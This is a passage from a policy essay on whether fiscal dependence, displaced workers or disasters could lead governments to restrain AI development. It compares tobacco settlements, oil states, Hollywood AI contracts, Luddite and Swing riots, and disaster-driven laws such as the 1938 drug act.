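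The payment formula helps explain why. Each state receives a fixed share of a total that depends on national shipments. New York's share is 12.76%, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke* (2025). If the settlement adds about 40 cents to a pack, as Viscusi and Hersch estimated, each pack a New Yorker decides not to buy costs New York about 5 cents and the other states about 35 cents. The states therefore face the free-rider problem that Olson described, and no single state has much reason to protect smoking within its borders. But the Illinois bond threatened every state's payment at once, and signing a joint brief took almost no effort.

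The formula also raises payments for inflation by at least 3% a year, so the total grows unless shipments fall by more than about 2.9% a year. Shipments fell from roughly 442 billion cigarettes in 1999 to 166 billion in 2024, or about 3.8% a year. At the 3% minimum, the total payment would have fallen by only about a fifth in nominal terms over those 25 years. Budget officials could adapt to such a slow decline more easily than to a missed payment.

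Bonds backed by tobacco settlement payments can reduce a state's stake in smoking, because investors take the loss if cigarette sales fall too fast. Richard Cordray, then Ohio's treasurer, gave this as a reason to sell them in 2007. By 2014, at least a third of the settlement money was going to investors. But the states kept some of the risk, and New Jersey gave up $406 million of future payments to rescue two especially expensive bonds. The first default came in June 2026, when a body that Nassau County, New York, had set up to borrow against its payments failed to pay, according to The Bond Buyer's *Uneasy investors ponder stressed tobacco bond market after default*.

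### How a tax can pay a government to restrain

A government that taxes a harmful product can make money by discouraging its use. Let t be the tax on a pack of cigarettes, p the price, and ε the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. If sellers pass the whole tax on to smokers, a small tax increase raises revenue whenever

ε × t/p < 1.

For cigarettes, with ε at about 0.4 to 0.7, the condition holds even where tax makes up most of the price. Suppose a pack costs $6, half of it tax, and the government adds 60 cents. The price rises 10%, and sales fall 5% if ε is 0.5. For every 100 packs previously sold, tax revenue rises from $300 to $342 (95 × $3.60).

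South Africa raised cigarette taxes from about a third of the retail price to about half between 1993 and 2009. Smoking per adult roughly halved, while tax revenue increased about ninefold before adjusting for inflation. After raising tobacco taxes, American states collected $20.3 billion from tobacco in 2003, 9% more than the year before. That total includes settlement payments, so the taxes may not explain the whole increase.

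By the same arithmetic, other kinds of restraint reduce revenue. An advertising ban that cut sales by 5% with the tax still at $3 would cost the government $15 of every $300, and a ban on cigarettes would cost it the full $300. A finance ministry that relies on tobacco money will therefore tend to favor higher prices over other controls. Very high taxes encourage smuggling, which raises ε until further tax increases reduce revenue.

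### When the state owns the industry

State ownership removes the separation between the industry and its regulators. The China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly all the cigarettes sold in China and shares its leadership with the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, the agency that oversees the industry. The industry paid the treasury about 1.5 trillion yuan in 2023, equal to roughly 7% of the government's general budget revenue.

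State ownership can also make a tax less effective. When China raised cigarette taxes in 2009, the state company absorbed most of the increase, so the money moved from one part of the government to another and smokers hardly noticed. When the government raised the tax again in 2015, it passed the increase on to smokers, and cigarette sales fell. A government that owns the industry can therefore restrain it, but no outside company or regulator forces it to.

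Oil exporters depend far more heavily on their product. Saudi Arabia collected about 757 billion riyals from oil in 2024, or 60% of its revenue, and still ran a deficit. Any lasting fall in world demand for oil would force it to borrow more, spend less or raise more from other taxes. Norway gets about 30% of state revenue from oil but has taxed carbon emissions since 1991, and nearly nine in ten new cars sold there in 2024 were electric. Discouraging gasoline use at home costs Norway little oil revenue because it exports almost all its oil. It has tried much less hard to limit drilling, which produces that revenue.

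The US government has begun to take stakes in the companies that supply AI. In August 2025 it acquired just under 10% of Intel, a chipmaker, mainly by converting promised subsidies into shares. That month Nvidia and AMD, which design the leading AI chips, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip if the government received 25%. OpenAI has also offered the government a 5% stake, according to the Townhall opinion article *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026).

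A share of export revenue gives a government a direct reason to loosen export restrictions. The United States limits chip exports to China for security reasons, but with a 25% share of revenue, the treasury gains $250 million from every $1 billion of approved sales. Sales of $10 billion would bring in $2.5 billion, about 0.05% of federal revenue, which is too little for the government to depend on. Trump's interest in Nvidia extends beyond that revenue. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a security scandal in November 2026, Trump lobbied the board, which reinstated Huang. In the same weeks, members of both parties in Congress were pressing for tighter limits on chip exports.

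### How much growth depends on data centers

A politician who limits an industry that drives growth may be blamed for a recession. Trump has called data centers the "oil of the next 20, 25 years". *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026), a partisan Townhall article, reports without giving a source that AI companies will absorb almost $1 trillion of investment in 2026 and now account for about 3.6% of the economy.

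Economists disagree about how much of US growth comes from AI investment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs's chief economist later put AI investment's net contribution for the whole year at about zero. Much of the gap comes from how they treat imports. National accounts add up spending and then subtract imports, because other countries produced those goods. A company that buys a Taiwanese chip raises investment and imports by the same amount, which leaves US output unchanged.

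Suppose AI investment in a $30 trillion economy rises by $300 billion in a year. That would add 1 percentage point to growth if all the money went on American-made goods and services. If two-thirds of it went on imported chips and other equipment, it would add only a third of a point. Growth depends on the increase in spending, so investment that stayed at the new level would add nothing to the next year's growth. Furman pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other businesses.

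These corrections mean that a cap on AI training would reduce US growth by less than the headline figures imply, at least in the short run, because part of the loss would fall on chipmakers abroad. They don't cover the productivity that better models might bring later, or the fall in share prices that a cap could cause. Politicians may react to the headline figures anyway. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a slower pace in the industry could bring short-term hardship but make the boom more sustainable.

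Local governments depend on data centers mainly for tax revenue, since a finished data center employs few people. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, gets nearly half its property tax revenue from data centers and says they pay $26 in tax for every dollar of services they use. Much of that tax is on computers, which lose value within a few years, so the county needs companies to keep buying new ones. A limit on the newest chips could therefore shrink its budget even if every data center stayed open.

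Yet in March 2025, after residents complained about noise, power lines and the loss of land, the county's supervisors ended the automatic right to build data centers on land zoned for them and began requiring a public hearing and a vote on each project. The money does not seem to have kept Congress from acting either. In September 2026 the House voted 417–3 for a bill on data centers' power costs, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill* (2026). The bill only requires state regulators to consider making the largest data centers pay the full cost of supplying them, and it would not limit what the industry can build.

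### Fear of a crash and the resolution against a bailout

In a financial crisis, a government can protect an industry it would otherwise restrict. A cap on AI training would reduce the expected income of companies that have borrowed to build data centers. If they defaulted, their lenders would lose money, and officials who had approved the cap would share the blame. A regulator who foresaw this might weaken the cap, much as the attorneys general asked for a smaller bond when Philip Morris threatened to miss its payment.

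In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal backstop for the company's borrowing and withdrew the remark within a day. Quartz reported that the White House ruled out a bailout and that its AI adviser noted the country had at least five major companies developing frontier models. If one lab failed, its rivals could take over its customers, which is a good reason not to rescue it. But a cap would affect all five companies at once, so the argument is less reassuring to a government considering a cap.

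On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies. It opposes emergency loans, capital injections and payoffs for executives, and asks Congress to help workers and retirees instead. A draft quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026) also rejects "exceptional regulatory support" for companies facing collapse. The resolution would not bind Congress if passed, and no rescue was under discussion. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate.

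The resolution also drew support from the right. The Townhall opinion article praised it because investors who expect a rescue have less reason to question a company's plans. They would also lend more, which would make a later restriction more dangerous to the financial system. A credible refusal to rescue the companies would therefore make restraint easier, but credibility is difficult because Congress can make a promise in a calm year and change its mind in a crisis.

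Governments can also help an industry without spending public money. In a 2026 opinion article, *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition that props up a struggling business. They apply it to a White House request on November 12, as AI shares were falling, that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The timing fits their account, but Trump had favored light regulation of AI well before the shares fell. Officials who fear a crash would act much like officials who want to deregulate, so this kind of dependence is hard to detect.

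### The intelligence curse

Under the dependence described so far, the public still votes and pays taxes. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could remove the public's tax contribution and weaken its vote. They reason that states and companies invest in people because people bring a return as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, or because people could remove them from power. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, employers will stop hiring, beginning with junior staff. States will then collect less from wages and more from AI companies, and schools will no longer pay for themselves in later taxes. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its people could also fall behind rivals that did not.

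Drago and Laine base their argument on the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people. Many such states have grown slowly and neglected public services, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine also suggest how to tell whether AI is having the same effect. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, compared with the 30% that Norway gets from oil. If AI money pushed the corporate share towards Norway's, that would be a warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to armies and courts, which also need people now and may not later. This implies that a government funded by AI would have less reason to limit it, while voters would lose the means to insist on limits.

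The evidence from oil states is mixed. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one commenter objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything. The essay itself, by Drago and Laine, includes a closer comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a person from natural resources, and each kept the same ruler from the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which uses the curse to argue for taxing AI, claims that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

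Eibl and Hertog think that rulers who fear revolt build welfare states. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt much less threatening. They also cite research finding that oil discoveries made most countries less democratic but did not harm those that were already strong democracies. On that evidence, the countries where most frontier labs are based start with some protection. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, doubts that past experience in the United States, Australia, Chile or Norway supports the resource curse. He was addressing the claim that oil and gas crowd out manufacturing, so his point bears only indirectly on whether states neglect their citizens.

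Another commenter on LessWrong thought that economic pressure works too slowly to matter, and that AI would more likely disempower people through a coup, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier once nobody needs people's work. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues more optimistically that growth from AI will enlarge the tax base and pay for better public services. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would still want to serve their citizens, even with the money to do so.

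At present, governments' reliance on taxes gives them a reason to worry about AI rather than protect it. Suppose an employee costs a company $100,000 a year, of which the government collects $30,000 in income and payroll taxes. If an AI system does the same work for $10,000, the company's profit rises by $90,000, and the government collects an additional $18,900 at the US corporate rate of 21%. The government is $11,100 worse off until the worker finds another job or the AI developer pays tax on its profits. AI developers may not pay much tax for some time. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026.

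*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax would replace some of the lost revenue. As with the cigarette tax, raising the rate could restrain use while increasing revenue, but capping AI use at a fixed rate would reduce revenue. Norway limits this kind of dependence by saving its oil income in a fund and spending only a small part each year. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) offers the fund as a model for AI but warns that AI companies, unlike Norway's oil fields, can move their profits to other countries.

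## Workers who lose from a technology as a force for restraint

The first of two parts of the blocking argument's sixth premise is that organized workers cannot outweigh an industry's interest in its product. Cigarettes and leaded gasoline harmed a scattered public, but a machine that replaces labor harms people who often work side by side and may each lose a livelihood. English farm laborers, American musicians, dockworkers and screenwriters have all fought such machines, with very different results.

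### When workers fight and when they leave

Workers in a threatened trade have advantages besides the selective incentives a union can offer. They are easy to find, and they notice who crosses a picket line. They can also strike, which hurts the employer directly, whereas consumers usually have to persuade a politician first.

A strike costs the strikers too. Let D be the wages they give up, L what each would lose by being replaced, and Δ the amount by which the strike lowers the chance of replacement. Striking pays for the workers only if

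Δ × L > D.

Someone who earns $80,000 a year gives up about $26,000 in a strike of 118 days, the length of the Hollywood actors' strike in 2023. If replacement would cost that person $200,000 in future earnings, the strike has to cut the risk of replacement by 13 percentage points to make up for the lost pay. If similar work is available nearby and replacement would cost only $30,000, the strike has to cut the risk by nearly 90 points. Workers with good alternatives therefore tend to leave, and those without them have the most reason to resist.

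Workers who lose from a technology often lack the means to restrain it. Workers without a vote cannot turn their grievances into law. Employers can replace strikers whose skills are common, and a rival elsewhere can adopt the technology and undercut any employer who gives in. The English machine breakers of the early nineteenth century faced all these problems.

### Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

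The Luddites were textile workers who raided workshops and destroyed machines between 1811 and 1816, first around Nottingham and later in Yorkshire and the North West. They sent threatening letters signed by the legendary weaver Ned Ludd. They mostly objected to employers using machines to cut pay, replace trained workers with children and make shoddy goods. Unions were illegal, and few of the workers could vote. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and in March 1812 Parliament made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death. That year the House of Commons also passed a bill to regulate the stocking trade, which would have met some of the knitters' demands, but the House of Lords rejected it.

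Some employers sympathized. After handloom weavers rioted against power looms in Lancashire in 1826, several local manufacturers tried to set a minimum wage for the weavers. The government would not enforce it, so any manufacturer who paid it risked losing business to those who did not.

The best statistical evidence concerns the Captain Swing riots, more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine breaking that began in Kent in August 1830. Farm laborers earned up to half their winter income by threshing grain by hand, and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) matches records of these machines from 60 regional newspapers and a set of farm surveys with riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

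That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared arson may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil, which affected purchases but, they assumed, had no other connection with riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers seldom grew on heavy clay. In their estimates, a parish made up entirely of heavy soil had 0.034 fewer machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil influenced riots only through machines, each machine caused 0.218/0.034, or about 6.4, additional riots. Parishes with lighter soil had no more unrest than others before 1830, which supports the assumption.

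An estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is probably much too high, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had published advertisements mentioning one. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still more than twice the average number of riots per parish.

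The riots also fit the inequality above. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive. According to *Kill the machines* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the riots were never just resistance to technology. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had also raised tensions.

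The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots may still have slowed the spread of new machines. In a working paper, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that the adoption and patenting of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that rioted. They left this claim out of the published article of the same title, so it is weak evidence.

### Musicians and dockworkers

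American musicians had legal unions and the vote, and by 1942 they were losing work to records played by radio stations and jukeboxes. On August 1 the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, stopped its members from making records for the commercial market. The record companies sold stockpiled recordings and made new ones with singers, who were outside the union, backed by vocal groups. Decca settled in September 1943. President Roosevelt later asked Petrillo to end the ban, but he refused, and RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944.

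The record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians to give free public concerts. The musicians had forced the makers of the new technology to compensate people it displaced. But the fund's income rose with record sales, so the union now benefited from the success of the technology it had fought, much as American states came to benefit from cigarette sales after the 1998 tobacco settlement. The victory also provoked Congress, which used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to bar employers from paying into funds that a union controlled alone. After a second recording ban in 1948, an independent trustee took over the payments.

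Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have come closer to a prohibition. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract raised wages by about 62% and kept an existing ban on equipment that works without any human involvement. Port operators may introduce partly automated machines, subject to guarantees about staffing.

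Geography helped the dockworkers, because a terminal cannot move abroad and the same contract covers the major container ports from New England to Texas, so shippers have few ways round it. Donald Trump also took their side in December 2024, before he returned to office. The union was defending a rule it already had, which Baumgartner's study of lobbying found to be much easier than winning a new one. But the ban is part of a contract that expires in 2030, when the dockworkers will have to defend it again.

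### What the Hollywood strikes won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck the film and television studios for 148 days, from May 2 to September 27, 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined in July and stayed out for 118 days. The Nation reported that the two strikes nearly halted the industry for six months. Streaming pay was a central issue in both, as was generative AI, which produces text, images or voices.

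The writers at first proposed that studios could not use AI to write or rewrite their material. The studios, which bargain jointly, refused and offered annual meetings to discuss the technology, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. A guide for members, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains what the guild obtained instead:

- AI is not a writer, so text it generates cannot count as literary material under the contract.
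- A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated script must still treat the writer as the first author, and cannot pay only a rewriting fee.
- A studio must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material.
- A writer may use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio cannot require it.

These clauses mainly protect pay and credit. A studio may still generate scripts, but it loses the most obvious saving, having software write a poor first draft and hiring a person cheaply to fix it. The same contract set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which limits how far a studio can shrink a writing team that uses AI. The guild could not settle whether studios may train AI on its members' scripts, but it reserved the right to argue that the contract or other law forbids this. The studios also agreed to meet with the guild at least twice a year, as the Authors Guild's *WGA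 Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* describes.

The actors focused on digital replicas, computer-made copies of a particular person's face or voice. Studios had to get actors' informed consent and pay them for replicas. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told the Los Angeles Times (*A 7% wage increase, new AI protections and other highlights*, 2023) that, with limited exceptions, actors would give consent when a studio used a replica rather than when they signed on. The rules also covered background actors, whom a studio could otherwise scan once and reuse in later crowds.

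The protections in the SAG-AFTRA agreement had important exceptions, however. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards* lists dubbing and some changes made after filming among the uses of certain replicas that did not require consent. The Los Angeles Times' *AI, raises and streaming bonuses* (2023) reported that the pay protections excluded actors who earned above a set level. For "synthetic performers", AI characters who resemble no particular actor, the studios promised only to notify the union and bargain in good faith, so a studio could avoid the rules on copying actors by using an invented character.

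### What the 2026 contracts changed

All three main Hollywood guilds signed four-year contracts in 2026 without striking. The WGA summary of the writers' deal describes the health fund as a key focus, and the deal provides $321 million for it. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* reports that the fund lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, partly because the 2023 strike left writers with less work. That strike, which won the AI clauses, had weakened the guild's finances before the next round of bargaining. Directors ratified a contract in June that they hoped would protect jobs during an industry slump (Ray 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*).

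| Issue | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by AI | No credit for AI, and no reduced fee for the writer | Unchanged |
| Training AI on scripts | Guild reserves its legal claims | Studios that license scripts for training must notify the guild and discuss the terms if asked |
| Replicas of real actors | Consent and pay, with exceptions | Consent for dubbing too, on productions that start filming from July 2027; no use during a strike where an actor could refuse to work |
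| Invented actors | Notice and bargaining | Only if they add "significant additional value", with arbitration |

The writers gained least. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) notes that studios did not commit to paying writers when licensing scripts for AI training.

The actors improved their position on synthetic performers, which had become an urgent issue after the publicity around an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood. People in the industry expected the union to ask for a "Tilly tax", under which a studio using a synthetic performer would pay what a human would have earned into a fund. That would have removed the saving on wages, so a studio would have used a synthetic performer only when it wanted something a human could not do. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called the fee a nonstarter.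 SAG-AFTRA says its separate contract for commercials, which has a similar principle, removes the economic advantages of synthetic performers.

For film and television, the union instead got the "significant additional value" test. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio must show this value over both a live actor and a digital replica of a real one. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages that may exceed a human performer's pay. The contract does not define the test, so its strength depends on arbitrators, who have yet to apply it. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, which could discourage a production with a tight schedule. He also conceded, in Newswav's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, that the rule is not a complete ban.

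Even a strong union can depend on a minority of its members to take part. Only 19.25% of SAG-AFTRA members returned a ballot on the new contract, and 91.42% of those who voted were in favor, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

Unions have a reason to accept money or procedure in place of a ban. Suppose a synthetic actor saves a studio $100,000 and costs a human actor $60,000. Any payment to the actor between those sums leaves both better off than a ban would, so two sides that bargain over nothing else should agree on one. A ban makes more sense when the money would not reach the people who lose, or when the union doubts it could keep collecting. Actors who were never considered for a role are hard to identify, so SAG-AFTRA had reason both to demand a fund and to insist on human performance. No payment can restore an industry's demand for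 labor. When actors complained in October 2026 about the lack of jobs, the union's president, Sean Astin, answered that "no agreement can make studios produce more", as quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

### Who is losing work to AI

Young people starting office careers are the most likely losers so far. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large payroll company to compare jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed jobs. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13% relative to others, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, while older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. In August 2026 they updated the gap to 19%. The update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", reports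 that the damage has not spread to the workforce as a whole.

Other economists doubt that AI explains much of this. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release, and that some of the change had begun earlier. High interest rates and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic could also have reduced openings for young programmers.

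These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish data stop in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could finish long tasks, and an average over all workers can hide losses among the youngest. The Yale measure would also not show a fall in hiring within a small group. The Stanford gap is the most direct evidence on young workers, but it is relative, so growth in other jobs can widen it, and it does not show how much of young workers' difficulty AI has caused.

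If the Stanford estimate is right, each person loses a lot, but the people affected are hard to organize. When a company stops hiring junior programmers, those who would have got the jobs have no shared workplace, do not know one another and cannot strike against an employer that never employed them. They also have no local council to petition, as residents who oppose a nearby data center do. Older programmers, who could strike, have mostly kept their jobs and may find AI useful. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belonged to a union in 2024, and the share was lower in finance and professional services, where much of the work exposed to AI is done.

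This could change if AI began to replace experienced staff quickly. These workers would lose more and know their colleagues, and many could no longer find similar work nearby. The Swing riots suggest that people react most strongly to sudden losses when they have no alternatives, although riots are a poor guide to what people who can vote will do. If the losses came slowly, people could move into other jobs, as laborers near the factory towns did.

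### What unions ask of legislatures

A Hollywood contract binds the studios, which mostly use AI, but not the frontier labs that develop it. To reach the labs, unions need laws or lawsuits. The WGA backed a California bill, AB 412, that would make developers tell copyright owners how their work had been used to train AI. It also backed a federal bill that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. In October 2026, it joined other unions in supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

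Other unions want limits on what employers may do with AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025 he also vetoed a bill, sponsored by the state's labor federation, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. The unions could win a majority in the legislature against technology companies, but California's constitution requires two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

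Licensed professions can restrain a technology more easily than other workers can, because the law already reserves work for them. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, with the support of the state's association of social workers. The ban covers only that use and does not restrict the underlying models.

None of these demands would cap the training of more capable models. The copyright lawsuits come closest, because a ruling that developers need permission to use protected work would make training more expensive and let rights holders refuse the use of some data. But writers could also sell that permission, and the guild has asked for compensation as well as consent. If developers paid enough, the writers would have the same reason as the musicians of 1944 to hope that the technology sold well.

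## Disasters and scandals that rouse the public

The other half of the blocking argument's sixth premise is that no disaster will rouse the public enough to outweigh the AI industry. History gives some reason to doubt this. The United States passed strict laws soon after a mass poisoning in 1937 and an oil spill in 1989, and in both cases earlier bills had been stuck in Congress for years. But it passed no comparable law after other disasters that were just as shocking, so shock alone does not explain the laws.

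### Focusing events and policy windows

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden disaster or scandal that draws public and political attention to a harm. Birkland's *After Disaster* examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Because he started from kinds of disaster rather than from successful laws, his cases include events that changed little. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) reported that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilize, with some trying to widen the dispute and others trying to contain it.

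Public attention alone does not produce a law, however. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes the political scientist John Kingdon's description of policymaking as three separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should fix. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals, and the strongest are well thought out and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon. A disaster mostly affects the problem stream, so a law follows only if somebody already has a workable bill and a legislator is ready to push it.

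Some invented numbers show how much the preparation matters. Suppose a disaster raises public attention to A times the level at which legislators feel they must act, and that attention then halves every h months. The window stays open for

h × log₂A months.

If A is 8 and h is 4, the window lasts 12 months. A finished bill that needs 8 months to get through Congress will pass. If supporters must first spend a year drafting the bill, they need 20 months, and only a disaster that drew four times as much attention would give them that long. Real attention fades less smoothly, because a second accident or a trial can revive it.

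### Four disasters compared

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin observed that scholars of regulation now routinely say new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They noted that this explanation of where regulation comes from competes with capture theory. A list of laws that followed disasters can't test the explanation, because it omits disasters that no law followed. The table therefore includes the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

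| Disaster | Deaths or damage | Bill already drafted? | Industry response | Time to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | Yes, Congress had considered bills since 1933 | The manufacturer denied responsibility | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Thousands of children with severe birth defects, few of them American | Yes, a 1961 bill on drug prices and patents | Drug companies fought the bill until the scandal | About 3 months after the American press took up the story |
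| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Yes, after 14 years of deadlock | Exxon apologized and paid for a cleanup | 17 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths and about 134 million gallons of oil | In part | BP set up a $20 billion fund, and its rivals blamed BP | No comparable safety law |

Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug, killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, without testing whether the mixture was safe. The law did not then require such a test. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none.

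FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* credits journalists and consumer groups with helping to push a reluctant Congress towards replacing the weak law of 1906. Committees held hearings on replacement bills in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but none became law. After the deaths, mothers of young victims wrote to President Roosevelt and women's organizations campaigned for the strongest possible law, according to ACSH, an advocacy group on science and health. Congress passed the bill in June 1938 with a new section on drug safety. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, it was the first American law to require companies to test drugs before selling them. The deaths thus led Congress to pass a stalled bill and to add a rule that would have prevented them.

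The thalidomide scandal helped pass a bill that was originally about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating those prices since 1959, and his bill would have limited drug companies' patents. By the summer of 1962, a Senate committee had removed much of what he wanted. Then the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Congress passed Kefauver's bill unanimously within three months.

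The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked, although thalidomide did work as a sedative and the problem was that it harmed unborn children. The law also strengthened safety checks by requiring the FDA to approve a drug before it went on sale. Previously, a drug could be sold if the agency did not object in time. Drug companies lost the fight over approval, but Congress left out the patent limits, so they kept the protection that mattered most to their prices.

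The Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Birkland attributes the end of the fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation to public outrage at the highly visible damage. Several more tanker spills in 1989 and early 1990 kept the subject in the news. Much of the earlier dispute had been over whether a federal law should replace stricter state rules on who pays for a spill. The 1990 Oil Pollution Act left the state rules in place and required a gradual switch to double-hulled tankers. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects people could not see, led to less concrete results. Birkland adds that the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarized.

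Deepwater Horizon spilled about twelve times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez and killed eleven workers. In July 2010 the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that added drilling safety rules to a leasing reform from the previous year. The Senate never voted on it, although the spill was well publicized. Oil flowed for 87 days, and a camera on the seabed showed it live.

Several things may explain the failure. Supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate in an election year, and BP capped the well two weeks before the House vote. President Obama's administration had also suspended deepwater drilling and broken up the agency that oversaw it on its own, so Congress may have felt less need to act. Politicians from the Gulf states attacked the suspension because it threatened jobs. The heads of other oil companies told Congress that they would not have drilled the well as BP did, and four of the companies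 promised $1 billion for equipment to contain future blowouts. In Birkland's terms, they were trying to contain the issue. The federal government tightened its rules on well control in 2016, but the next administration relaxed them in 2019 without needing a vote in Congress.

The number of deaths does not predict which disasters led to laws. Nobody died when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but Congress still acted. Having a bill already prepared seems to matter more, though four cases are too few to prove it, and the 2010 disaster did not lead to a law even though the House had a partly prepared bill. The three disasters that did lead to laws also partly support the blocking argument, because opponents had held up or weakened each bill until the disaster.

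### Press coverage and congressional votes

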